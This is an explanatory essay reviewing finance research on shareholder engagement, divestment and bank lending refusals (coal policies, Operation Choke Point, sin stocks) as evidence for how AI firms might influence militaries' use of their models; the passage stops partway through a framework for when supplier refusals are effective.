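# Engagement or Divestment: What Research on Responsible Investing Suggests about AI Firms and Militaries

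## What are engagement and divestment, and how could either change a company?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell it to armed forces, which sometimes want to use it in ways the developer objects to. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed with the Pentagon over their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A developer in this position can keep supplying the military and negotiate over the uses, or withhold its product, either entirely or only for the uses it objects to.

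Investors have argued over a similar choice for much longer, and the two debates share many arguments. Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) defended the company's bid for a large defence cloud contract partly by arguing that a firm that leaves the military market has less opportunity to join the public debate about responsible use. Shareholders who keep their stake in a company they disapprove of reason in much the same way. A contributor to Small Wars Journal argued that when one vendor declines, the government turns to another, a point also familiar from investing. The case for refusing military work has a counterpart in investing too. In Chicago Booth's *To Drive Change, Should Investors Divest or Engage?*, Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, described the wish not to have "blood on your hands" that people felt after Russia invaded Ukraine and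 applied to the companies they invested in, worked for or bought from.

Economists have tried to measure what investors achieve by staying invested or selling their shares, so their research is a natural place to look for evidence. The findings may not apply to AI firms and militaries, because a military has no shares and an AI firm deals with it as a supplier.

Engagement means keeping a stake in a company and using dialogue, votes or shareholder proposals (resolutions that investors put to a vote at the general meeting) to change what it does. Divestment means selling a company's securities, such as shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, because of what the company does. Economists call engagement "voice" and divestment "exit", after Albert Hirschman, who compared the two responses in 1970.

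Much divestment follows an exclusion rule, a published criterion under which an investor or index drops a company. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which agreed a set of definitions with two other industry bodies, gives the example of a threshold at 10% of revenue from tobacco. A company can learn from such a rule what it would have to change, but not from a sale without explanation. In practice, engagement and divestment overlap. Many investors do both, and *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020), a review of 64 studies and other contributions, counts the threat to sell as a form of engagement.

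### Where the money goes

Suppose some investors object to a security camera company because it sells cameras to a police force that tracks dissidents. A pension fund that owns 1% of the company sells its one million shares to an insurer at $10 each. The insurer pays the fund $10 million, and the company receives no money. Divestment from a listed company usually happens this way, on the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares with each other.

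If the camera maker wants to build a factory, it can borrow from a bank, issue bonds or sell newly created shares. These are all new finance, meaning that they put money into the company itself. An investor who declines to take part withholds money the company hoped to spend, whereas the pension fund did not.

The secondary market affects new finance through the cost of capital, which is the return a company must offer to those who fund it. Suppose everyone expects the camera maker to earn $1 a share every year and pay it all out. At $10 a share, a buyer gets 10% a year. If enough investors sell for the price to fall to $9.50 while the business stays the same, a buyer gets 1/9.50, or about 10.53%. Raising money from shareholders now costs the company 53 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more. To raise $95 million for the factory, it must issue 10 million new shares instead of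 9.5 million. A factory that would earn 10.3% a year was worth building when the cost of capital was 10%, but it isn't at 10.53%.

This chain can break if selling the shares barely lowers their price. Buyers of the unwanted shares end up holding more of the camera maker than a well-spread portfolio would, and may want a discount for that. If plenty of similar shares are on offer, buyers can rearrange their holdings cheaply and the discount will be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* argues that a group of ethical investors is very unlikely to move a price much, because stock exchanges exist to keep prices stable while people trade.

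Even if divestment lowers a company's share price, the company may not change what it invests. A company that can pay for a new factory out of past profits doesn't need to sell new shares, so its managers may ignore the lower price. Kölbel and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such a price change affects a company's investment only when the company depends on outside money. Small and young firms, and firms in countries with less developed financial markets, are more likely to depend on it than large listed ones.

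### Four routes to influence

An investor who wants the camera maker to drop its police customer has roughly four ways to bring that about. (Finer divisions are possible: a 2024 review, *The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, identifies fifteen mechanisms.)

Divestment could change a company by raising its cost of capital, as the arithmetic above describes. That could slow the company's growth, or give managers a reason to reform so that the investors come back. Managers whose pay depends on the share price would have that reason even if the company never issued another share. Either way, many investors have to sell for the same reason, because one fund's sale is too small to matter.

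Refusing a company capital is more direct. If a bank turns down a loan or investors leave a new bond unsold, the company goes without the money unless it can find it elsewhere. The effect therefore depends heavily on substitution, the replacement of a departing investor, lender or supplier by another. If a second bank offers the same loan on the same terms a week later, the first bank's refusal has only delayed the company by a week.

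Direct persuasion does not require a change in price. Shareholders talk to managers, file proposals, vote, and sometimes put up their own candidates for the board. Votes give managers a reason to listen, but a small investor rarely has enough of them alone. Engine No. 1, an investment fund, forced changes to the board of the oil company Exxon Mobil. David Swift of Engine No. 1 told the Chicago Booth audience that the fund had needed the support of three very large asset managers, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard.

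An investor who sells hands these votes to the buyer, who may not care about the police contract. Zingales concluded from this that engagement and divestment interfere with each other. When sympathetic investors sell, those who remain are further from a majority. The remaining investors are also holding shares whose price the sellers hope to push down.

The remaining channel is reputation and politics, where people other than the company's investors apply the pressure. When a pension fund announces that it has sold its camera shares, the price may not move, but the news may still reach journalists, customers, legislators and the engineers the company wants to hire. Shareholders who engage can also use publicity, for example by criticising management in the press. In 2020 Kölbel and colleagues could find no study of how far investors' exclusions had stigmatised companies. In *Exit vs. Voice*,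 Ormazabal (2025) describes one of the first systematic attempts to study this, and judges the evidence for engagement more conclusive than that for divestment.

The routes also differ in what they change. Kölbel and colleagues write a company's impact on the world, in simplified form, as a product:

I = q × A

Here A is how much the company does, and q is the average effect of each unit. Their example is a solar panel maker that sells 10,000 panels a year. Each panel saves three tonnes of carbon emissions over its life, so a year's sales save 30,000 tonnes. An investor whose money lets the company make 10% more panels adds 3,000 tonnes to that saving. An investor who persuades it to recycle old panels, raising the saving per panel by 10%, also adds 3,000 tonnes.

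The two are less interchangeable for the camera maker. Making capital more expensive or refusing it first affects A, and a company that makes 10% fewer cameras makes fewer for shops and hospitals as well as for the police. The investors objected to only one customer, which is a matter of q. Withholding capital will change q only if the company's managers understand what the investors want and find it cheaper to comply than to keep paying more for capital.

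### Changing a company and keeping out of it

All of this assumes that the investor is trying to change the company, but many investors are not, or not mainly. Kölbel and colleagues mention Quakers who divested to avoid supporting the slave trade and colleges that divested to challenge apartheid in South Africa. The colleges wanted influence, while the Quakers, on this description, wanted to avoid complicity, which they could do as soon as they sold, whatever happened to the trade afterwards. Zingales gives the example of a Mormon investor who will not make money from wine but has no particular wish to stop other people from making it.

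Large institutions have written the second aim into their rules. The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022) had the stated purpose of keeping Norway's sovereign wealth fund from investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. That statement does not mention improving the companies' behavior. Norway has since suspended this arrangement. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), in force since November 2025, refer only to identifying such companies, and the fund's Council on Ethics no longer recommends exclusions, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

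Evidence about influence cannot settle whether an investor should avoid complicity, but it can be relevant, depending on why holding the shares is supposed to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three reasons. The first is that profiting from other people's wrongdoing is wrong in itself, in which case the pension fund should sell even if its sale has no effect on anyone. The second is that owning the shares expresses support for what the company does, which also does not depend on any effect on the cost of capital. The third is that the investor helps to cause the harm, which is partly a factual claim. If buying an existing share gives the company no money and does not change its cost of capital, it is hard to say how the investor helps. Someone who holds this view can reply that the right test is what would happen if every investor acted the same way, but that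 reply needs its own defence.

The same distinction applies in the debate about AI and the military. A developer may refuse a contract because it thinks refusal will change what the military does, or because it does not want its models used for that work. Research on investors can support or undermine the first reason, but it has little bearing on the second.

### How researchers look for an effect

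Suppose the investors do want influence and press the camera maker, and a year later it drops the police contract. That alone does little to show that the investors caused the change, because the company might have dropped the contract anyway. Kölbel and colleagues define investor impact as a change in the company's own impact that the investor's activity causes, and that would not have happened otherwise. Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they estimate it in three main ways.

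An event study uses share prices over a few days to estimate the effect of news, such as an investor's announcement that it is divesting. The researcher works out how the company's shares would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and treats the difference as the effect of the announcement. If the market falls 1% that day, and the camera maker usually moves in line with it but falls 1.5%, the effect is a drop of half a percentage point. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2025), whose work Ormazabal summarises, used a similar approach to study institutional investors' divestment announcements. They found limited short-term effects on prices, although media scrutiny of the companies could increase. The method is quick and isolates the effect of the news fairly well, but it misses any price change that happened earlier because traders expected the announcement. It also measures only the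 share price, which can fall without the company changing its conduct.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group measures conduct directly. For example, factories whose owners are under investor pressure might cut their emissions by 10% over three years, while factories of similar companies that nobody pressed cut theirs by 6%. The researcher would attribute the difference of four percentage points to the investors. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a new law or a rise in fuel prices. It relies on the assumption that emissions in the two groups would have changed in parallel if the investors had done nothing. A researcher can check whether they did so in earlier years but cannot test the assumption directly.

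In a randomised experiment, researchers might, for example, choose at random which half of a list of companies receives a letter from investors. With enough companies, the two halves will be alike on average, even in ways that no database records. This gives the strongest grounds for attributing a later difference between them to the letter. The method suits cheap measures such as letters, because few investors would choose at random whether to sell a billion-dollar holding.

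Researchers go to this trouble because investors choose their targets. Investors have limited staff and like to report successes, so they have grounds to approach companies that look ready to agree. The studies that Kölbel and colleagues review show that requests succeed more often at firms that have complied with earlier ones and at firms that already had high ratings for their environmental and social record. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect which companies investors chose. Approaching a company in the middle of a scandal can also bias the results, because some improvement was likely even without the investor's letter. Researchers can deal with part of this by comparing each company with others that have a similar record, but it is harder to account for a chief executive who had already decided to reform before the investors called.

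## Does selling shares make capital dearer for the company?

Investors who buy the pension fund's shares in the camera company take on more of that company's risk, and may want a discount in return. The larger the discount they require, the more divestment raises the company's cost of capital.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, model a market in which green investors refuse to hold polluters' shares. The remaining investors have to own all of those shares, so the risk is spread over fewer people. They will only hold the shares at a lower price, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter can win the green investors back by cleaning up, and does so if it saves more on capital than the cleanup costs. With parameter values that Heinkel and colleagues considered realistic, green investors had to control more than 20% of funds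 before any polluter would reform. The evidence at the time put their share at 10% at most.

### A formula for the effect

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) gives a short formula for the effect of selling shares on a company's cost of capital. The Journal of Financial Economics published the paper in 2025.

change in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

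The change is measured between the targeted companies and all the others, against a market in which nobody objects to anything. The symbols mean:

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return per year that investors expect from shares over a safe asset.
- V is the targeted companies' share of the total value of the stock market.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold the targeted companies.
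- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on the targeted shares and on the rest of the market. At 1 the two move in lockstep, and at 0 they are unrelated.

Berk and van Binsbergen counted American companies as clean if they were in FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet environmental and social criteria, and as dirty if they were only in the broader FTSE index of American shares. The dirty companies made up 27% of the market by value, and the correlation between the two groups' returns was 0.93. About 2% of the money in mutual funds was in funds with environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims. They used the historical market risk premium of 6%.

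Suppose 100 investors with $100 each own the whole market, and each holds $27 of dirty shares. If two of them sell, the other 98 must buy $54 of dirty shares, or about 55 cents each. That is 0.55% of each buyer's wealth, given by V × γ/(1 − γ), where V is the dirty shares' fraction of the market (27%) and γ is the sellers' fraction of total wealth (2%). Dirty and clean shares tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.93, so a buyer can offset most of the added risk by holding fewer clean shares. The fraction that can't be offset is 1 − 0.93², or about 13.5%. Multiplying 0.55% by 13.5% and then by the 6% market risk premium gives an effect on the cost of capital of about 0.0045%. Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044%.

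That would add about $4,200 a year to the camera maker's cost of funding its $95 million factory. A factory that earns 10.3% a year would still be worth building at a cost of capital of 10.0044%.

The effect stays small under other reasonable inputs. Industry groups that represent impact investors have put γ as high as 33%, which raises the effect to about 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a narrower set of targets, the companies that no socially conscious mutual fund held. These made up 18% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest. With γ back at 2%, the effect was 0.79 basis points.

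For the cost of capital to rise by a full percentage point, γ/(1 − γ) would have to equal 0.01 / (0.06 × 0.27 × 0.135), or about 4.6, which makes γ about 82%. The formula is only an approximation, and it is less reliable here because the remaining 18% of investors would have to borrow to own 27% of the market. Berk gave a similar figure, at least 86%, when he discussed an earlier draft in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

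Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in actual share prices. They used the FTSE4Good index, which companies enter and leave as their ESG records change. If clean investors affect share prices, a company's price should jump when it enters the index and drop when it leaves. Using index holdings from 2002 to 2021, they estimated that entry raised the price by 24 basis points (0.24%), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A price rise of that size would lower the cost of capital by much less, about 2.4 basis points for a company like the camera maker, which pays out $1 a year on a $10 share. They also found almost no difference in average returns between companies inside and outside the index, though they acknowledge that this estimate is imprecise.

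They conclude that investors who want influence should buy shares and use their votes. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) cites their result as a reason to doubt that investors can do much to help sustainable firms grow by making capital cheaper for them.

### When few investors are willing to buy

The formula assumes that every investor who doesn't object to the dirty companies will buy their shares at a low enough price, but many won't. An index fund, for example, holds every company in an index in proportion to its market value. When the pension fund sells its camera shares, the number of shares in existence stays the same, so an index fund has no reason to buy any. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that includes such funds.

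The model's market has 500 companies. At the end of each year for ten years, green investors sell their shares in the five companies with the highest emissions. Passive investors hold the whole market throughout, so only active investors can buy those shares. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much money green investors have relative to active investors.

Neither quantity is easy to pin down. Cheng and colleagues let green investors make up between 5% and 15% of the market, in line with estimates of the size of sustainable funds. Passive funds held 53% of the combined assets of active and passive funds in the US equity market at the end of 2021. Many managers who call themselves active also stay close to an index or rarely trade, so Cheng and colleagues let the passive share of non-green money run from 50% to 90%. These are their results for the companies that green investors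 drop first:

| Green investors | Active investors | Climate risk in the model | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | none | 1–2 | 0.2–0.5% |
| 15% | 8.5% | none | 18–24 | 2.8–6.3% |
| 30% | 7% | none | 41–49 | 6.0–12.5% |
| 15% | 8.5% | small | 22–30 | 4.5–9.1% |
| 15% | 8.5% | large | 93–136 | 10.8–13.6% |

The top row is consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's findings. In the second row, sellers hold 15% of the market and buyers hold 8.5%, so each active investor has to add nearly twice their usual holding of the dropped companies. The third row describes a future with twice as many green investors as the highest current estimate.

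Climate risk here means the chance that something hurts all the heavy emitters at once, such as a new carbon tax. Active investors who buy these companies then own shares that could fall together, so they ask for a larger discount. In Berk and van Binsbergen's terms, the dirty shares are now poorer substitutes for the rest of the market. The last row assumes that climate shocks for the dirtiest companies are about 30% as large as business-cycle shocks. Cheng and colleagues know of no empirical estimates of that number, so the 93 to 136 basis points show what could happen under one assumption and are not a measurement.

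The upper figures also depend on a generous count of green investors, because the 5% to 15% range includes sustainable funds of every kind. Funds that follow the model's net zero strategy held only $289 billion in early 2023. However, a large company's share price falls more than a small one's, because active investors have to absorb more of the same risk. When Cheng and colleagues made one of the dirtiest companies four times as large as in the main version, its share price fell by 7.4% to 12.6% in the second scenario.

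In the model, when investors know that green funds will drop a company in ten years, about 70% of the eventual price fall happens immediately. An event study of the exclusion itself could miss that part of the effect.

### Evidence from investors' trades

Cheng and colleagues have to assume how readily investors buy shares that others no longer want. Van der Beck (2022), in *Flow-Driven ESG Returns*, estimated this from institutions' actual trades. To separate cause from effect, he used the purchases funds make when they reinvest dividends, which are largely unrelated to the companies' prospects. He found that extra demand for 1% of a green company's shares raises their price by about 1.11%. Each dollar moved from the market as a whole into a typical ESG portfolio added $0.40 to the value of green shares. In a later version of the paper, van der Beck (2023) put this at $0.70.

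These effects are far larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula predicts. If the 1.11% also applied to sales of unpopular shares, the pension fund alone could lower the camera maker's share price by about 1% by selling its 1% stake. The company's cost of capital would rise by about 11 basis points for as long as the price stayed down.

Van der Beck also examined index entries like those Berk and van Binsbergen had studied, and found that funds tracking the index did not always buy a company when it joined. Where these funds traded heavily, the company's returns were significantly higher. This probably explains part of the disagreement, because an average over all entries includes many that did not change demand for the shares.

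Cheng and colleagues checked their model against van der Beck's later figure of $0.70. In the model, a dollar that moves into green shares adds between $0.04 and $0.10 to their value if half of non-green money is passive, and between $0.20 and $0.53 if 90% is passive. Because even the higher range is below $0.70, they infer that truly active investors may hold less than a tenth of non-green money. If so, the second row of the table is a better guide than the first, at least for the dirtiest companies.

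### Why do sin stocks earn so much more?

A much larger figure comes from companies that many institutions have avoided for decades. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies from 1965 to 2006. These "sin stocks" earned 29 basis points a month more than comparable shares. Without tobacco, they earned 21 basis points a month more, or about 2.5% a year. If investors demanded all of that 2.5% because others had shunned the companies, shunning would have raised the cost of capital by about 250 basis points, more than 500 times Berk and van Binsbergen's central estimate.

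Some evidence suggests that shunning contributed. Institutions held about 23% of the average sin stock and 28% of comparable stocks. The gap came from institutions sensitive to public criticism, such as pension plans and universities, while mutual funds held their normal share. Sin stocks were also 15% to 20% cheaper relative to measures such as book value, a discount that Hong and Kacperczyk translate into roughly 2% a year of extra return. They also found an extra return of about 2.5% a year in Canada and seven large European markets, though with weaker statistical support.

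But shareholders in these companies also bore unusual risks. Tobacco companies faced the threat of enormous lawsuits until they settled with state governments in 1997, and investors would have wanted compensation for that risk even if nobody had objected to smoking. Hong and Kacperczyk include litigation risk in their own explanation. Its effect is hard to separate from that of shunning, because when fewer people are willing to hold a company's shares, each of them owns more of the company and carries more of its legal risk.

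High past returns can also come from good luck. If investors in 1980 expected gambling companies to grow slowly and the companies then grew quickly, shareholders would have earned high returns even though the companies had never paid more for capital. Hong and Kacperczyk raise this possibility, and it is one reason they looked at valuations as well as returns.

The same difficulty affects studies of polluters. Cheng and colleagues compare their model with a 2021 paper by Bolton and Kacperczyk, which found that expected returns differed by 180 basis points between companies one standard deviation apart in their direct carbon emissions. The closest version of their model produces a difference of 107 to 155 basis points. Green investors account for only 11 to 14 of those points, and the rest is compensation for climate risk. This split depends on the model, but it shows that returns can differ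 widely even when divestment has a small effect.

Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) found in *Ethical exclusions* that the companies excluded by Norway's sovereign wealth fund earned an excess return of 5%, yet their share prices barely reacted to the exclusions. If exclusion raised the camera maker's cost of capital from 10% to 15%, its share price would fall from $10 to $6.67. Traders may have expected some of the exclusions, but a fall of a third would still be easy to see. Most of the excess return therefore probably came from something other than exclusion.

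The estimates therefore differ partly because they measure different things. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate what happens to a broad group of companies when a few investors divest and everyone else is willing to buy. Cheng and colleagues look at the dirtiest companies when few investors are willing to buy their shares, and Hong and Kacperczyk measure a difference in returns that could have several causes. Evidence from actual trades suggests that the very lowest figures are too low, but the 250 basis points cannot be read as the effect of divestment. For a large listed company with today's investors, divestment seems most likely to raise the cost of capital by somewhere between almost nothing and a quarter of a percentage point. An early study of the boycott of apartheid South Africa also found little effect on share prices.

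### Does dearer capital improve conduct?

Heinkel and colleagues' condition for reform can be used to estimate how much such a rise would influence a company. The camera maker has 100 million shares at $10 each and earns $100 million a year. Suppose investors require a 10% return if it drops its police customer and slightly more if it doesn't. If the extra return is 0.44 basis points, dropping the customer pays only if the contract earns less than about $44,000 a year. If it is 24 basis points, the threshold is about $2.3 million. An increase of that size could lead the company to drop a minor contract, but not one that matters to the business.

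Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, raise the more troubling possibility that more expensive capital makes polluting companies pollute more. They measure "impact elasticity", the change in a company's environmental impact caused by a change in its cost of capital. Companies that were already green hardly changed their impact when financing became cheaper, but the impact of heavy polluters got significantly worse when financing became more expensive.

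This could happen because cleaning up often costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a power company can spend $100 million on cleaner equipment that will save it $11 million a year in fuel. At a cost of capital of 10%, the equipment is worth buying. At 12% it isn't, and the company keeps running the old plant. Cheng and colleagues mention the same risk, that polluters will find it more expensive to invest in greening their business.

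Hartzmark and Shue also argue that sustainable investors reward the wrong companies. They point out that a 1% change in a heavy polluter's emissions matters more than a 100% change at a typical green company, because the polluter emits so much more. Yet investors tend to look at percentage reductions, so a green company can earn praise for a trivial cut, while a polluter that achieves a small but difficult one usually stays excluded. A polluter that expects to stay excluded whatever it does has little reason to cut its emissions.

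Hartzmark and Shue's finding does not contradict Berk and van Binsbergen's. The effect of divestment on emissions is the change in the company's cost of capital multiplied by the company's response to that change. If the change is a fraction of a basis point, divestment will have very little effect, good or bad. Hartzmark and Shue's result matters most if the higher estimates of the change are right, because investors would then have enough power to make things worse.

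Some evidence suggests that polluters do respond when they have something to gain. *Doing Good* (2026) compares companies that joined sustainability indexes with similar companies that did not. The companies that joined reduced their greenhouse gas emissions by 12.9 tonnes per million dollars of revenue relative to the others. Carbon-intensive companies reduced theirs by 79.4 tonnes, while greener ones showed no significant change. A separate test using indexes with a clear cut-off for entry gave consistent results.

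That fits Hartzmark and Shue's view that polluters are the companies worth influencing, but it suggests a different way to influence them. An index that admits the better companies in a dirty industry gives polluters a reason to improve, which a blanket exclusion does not. The result is limited evidence on the cost of capital, because index membership also brings publicity, which companies may value more than slightly cheaper finance. Also, if a company grows, its total emissions can rise even while its emissions per dollar of revenue fall.

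It is less clear that Hartzmark and Shue's argument applies beyond environmental issues. A power company needs capital to replace a dirty plant, so making capital more expensive can hinder the change investors want. The camera maker doesn't need to build anything to stop selling to the police. It only has to give up the income, which a slightly higher share price might or might not make up for.

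## What happens when lenders refuse new money?

Selling a large company's shares has little effect on its cost of capital, mostly because other investors are willing to buy them. Losing a bank may cause a company more trouble, because a new bank lacks the knowledge the old one gained over years of lending and may charge more or decline to lend. Economists have studied several cases in which banks refused to lend for moral or political reasons, and the results range from closed power stations to no effect.

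### Banks and the coal industry

Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, study the policies that banks have adopted, mostly since the 2015 Paris climate agreement, to limit their coal business. Refusing new money should be most likely to work in coal, because mines and power stations cost a great deal to build and take decades to pay back. Coal companies fund them largely with debt, and banks either lend the money or arrange the sale of the bonds.

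The policies differ widely. MUFG, a Japanese bank, stopped financing new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops to reach the coal. Barclays went much further when it stopped financing new and expanded coal mines and power stations in 2019. In 2020 it also began to phase out general loans to companies that depend on coal, starting with those that earned more than half their revenue from it.

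To compare such policies, Green and Vallee rewrote each one as a set of logical rules and applied the rules to 14 imaginary requests for money, such as financing for a new power station or a general loan to a mining company. A policy's strength is the fraction of these requests that the bank would have to refuse. At their strictest, MUFG's policy scores 0.14 (2 of the 14) and Barclays' scores 0.93 (13 of the 14). In Green and Vallee's January 2024 draft, about 96% of the policies eventually rule out financing a new coal power station for a new customer. Only 30% rule out a general loan to an existing mining customer that gets at least a fifth of its revenue from coal, although the customer could spend the loan on a mine.

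Banks with stronger policies against financing coal reduced that financing more after 2015. But their customers might have wanted less money, so Green and Vallee compared banks that served the same company in the same year. A company's demand for debt is the same whichever bank it asks, so any difference in financing should come from the banks. Those with strong policies provided significantly less.

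### Did coal companies find the money elsewhere?

A coal company that loses one bank can try another, so the next step was to measure its total borrowing. Here the danger is that banks drop the companies that were failing anyway. Green and Vallee got around this by looking at which banks each company had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. They calculated a company's exposure in each later year as:

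exposure = sum over its old banks of (bank's share of the company's 2009–2013 financing × strength of the bank's policy that year)

Suppose two coal companies are the same size and operate in the same country. One raised half its money through a bank whose policy now rules out 80% of the test requests and half through a bank with no policy, so its exposure to coal policies is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The other used only banks that never adopted a policy, so its exposure is zero. Neither company chose its banks with coal policies in mind. If the exposed company starts to borrow less than the other, the policies are the likely reason.

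In the draft, a rise in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) reduced a company's annual debt issuance by about 20%. The reduction is about 15% in Green and Vallee's September 2024 slides. The companies did not make up the loss by issuing shares or by borrowing more from banks without policies. The slides show weak evidence that they borrowed somewhat more from lenders other than banks, but their total borrowing still fell. They had trouble replacing the lost debt partly because the banks that adopted policies had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt.

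The slides give the example of CONSOL Energy, an American coal company that sought to renew a $400 million credit line. Nine lenders, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, left the group, which removed about $280 million. Smaller banks replaced about $140 million of that, some by increasing their existing share and others, such as Summit Community Bank, by joining the group. CONSOL ended up with $260 million.

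The draft's estimates imply that the same rise in exposure cut borrowing by about 36% at smaller coal companies and 14% at larger ones, though the 14% figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Closed power stations

Green and Vallee also examined whether the owners ran their power stations differently, using each company's peak exposure. One standard deviation of this measure is about 0.24, the level a company would reach if it had raised about a quarter of its money from banks that later banned every kind of coal finance on the list. After 2015, an increase of that size made a plant 41% more likely to close in any given year. Peak exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which suggests that these owners had not simply been running worse plants all along. Emissions also fell at exposed companies' plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia, where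 plant-level emissions data were available.

The drop in debt issuance came mainly from mining companies, though, and power companies' new borrowing fell very little. Green and Vallee attribute this to electricity producers' ability to raise money to move away from coal, which many of the policies allow. If they are right, the policies closed power stations partly by changing what their owners could raise money for, and not only by leaving them short of money.

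The published article estimates that bank policies have prevented 620 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. That is roughly the lifetime emissions of 12 million petrol cars, using the January 2024 draft's figure of about 50 tonnes per car. The draft gave a higher estimate of one billion tonnes, but described it as an upper bound because other power stations had to replace some of the lost electricity. The published estimate covers emissions from energy production as a whole, so it may account for that replacement. Even on the draft's estimate, existing policies would deliver only about 12% of the cut in coal-power emissions needed by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C.

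The study's method assumes that companies with strict banks were not already heading for decline. Green and Vallee checked this and found that these companies' borrowing had, if anything, grown slightly faster before the policies. But the results still call for some caution, because a single bank, ING of the Netherlands, accounts for about 37% of the weight behind the main estimate, so anything unusual about ING's customers would affect it considerably.

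The study also compares exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it doesn't show that total coal finance fell. According to campaign groups' figures in Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), commercial banks provided more than $385 billion to the coal industry in three years, and the amount was rising again. Both findings can be true, because less exposed companies may be borrowing more.

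### Refusals that changed little

Some banks had earlier adopted similar policies against mountaintop removal coal mining. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023), in *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, examined lending by the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry between 2000 and 2020. The policies did not significantly reduce the number or size of loans to companies that mined this way, and the companies did not mine less.

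The obvious explanation is that many banks kept lending. Haushalter and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with banks announcing the policies under pressure and to improve their green credentials. Larger banks and banks under media pressure were more likely to make real cuts. Loose wording may also have helped borrowers. For example, Wells Fargo's policy ruled out credit to coal producers "engaged primarily" in mountaintop removal, which might have allowed loans to a producer that used the method at a minority of its mines.

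Banks refused new loans during Operation Choke Point, but it made little difference. In 2013 the US Justice Department began using subpoenas and threats of sanctions to make banks drop customers in legal but controversial trades, such as firearms dealers, tobacco sellers and online gambling companies. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, followed 5,670 affected companies through confidential Federal Reserve records. The case is close to a natural experiment because the department's choice of banks appears unrelated to how much they lent to these trades.

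The targeted banks cut their credit commitments to small and medium-sized companies by about 10% and ended more relationships outright. The companies opened relationships with banks outside the operation at a 74% higher rate than before. Their total credit, interest rates, investment and profits did not change. The smaller companies had to accept shorter loans and pledge collateral more often, and those with heavy debts lost a modest amount of credit. Large companies kept their credit lines at the targeted banks, and the profitable ones even increased their total credit, perhaps as insurance against being dropped later.

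In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, Billy Xu, one of the economists, blames the failure on the operation targeting only some banks. That is probably part of it, but the targets included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, three of the largest banks in the country. It must also have mattered that tobacco and gun shops need fairly ordinary loans. Many banks can assess such loans, but few can finance a coal mine.

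### Less money, same emissions

A third group of banks made broad climate promises instead of singling out an industry. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024, *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*) studied 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, whose members promise to set emissions targets in line with climate science. Like Green and Vallee, they used past lending relationships, from 2000 to 2012, to identify which companies the promises would affect.

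These promises reduced lending. Among companies with ties to the committed banks, those with emissions one standard deviation higher lost about 10% of their bank debt and 5.5% of their total debt, relative to companies without such ties. Other lenders did not replace the lost lending. The high emitters also invested less and shrank.

But their emissions did not fall. The companies became more profitable, which suggests that they had dropped their less lucrative or longer-term investments and kept the dirty ones. They also improved their environmental ratings, mainly by disclosing more. Kacperczyk and Peydró regard this as consistent with greenwashing.

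This may be partly because the banks cut credit to high emitters even if those firms had made climate commitments of their own. Hartzmark and Shue's worry about polluters that stay excluded whatever they do seems to apply here.

The evidence that these broad commitments affect borrowing is less firm than the evidence for coal policies. When Kacperczyk and Peydró compare only companies in the same narrow industry, the effect on debt stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant. Green and Vallee also test the broad commitments on the coal companies in their sample and find no detectable effect on borrowing, while the specific coal policies still have one.

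Companies can also respond to pressure by selling the assets people object to. According to Green and Vallee's summary, Duchin, Gao and Xu's *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2022) found that environmental and social concerns led companies to sell polluting plants, which then polluted as much under their new owners, so only the sellers' records improved. Green and Vallee think this is a smaller problem for coal power, and cite research showing that private, institutional and foreign owners together hold only 11% of American coal-fired capacity.

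### Four conditions for an effective refusal

These cases differ in ways that would matter for any supplier, whether it provides loans or lenses. None of the studies puts it this way, but a simple product captures how much a customer loses when some of its suppliers refuse:

loss = s × k × (1 − r) × d

- s is the refusers' share of the outside supply the customer was using.
- k is the fraction of their supply that the refusers really withdraw.
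- r is the fraction of the withdrawn supply that the customer replaces from others.
- d is the fraction of the customer's needs that it meets from outside suppliers at all.

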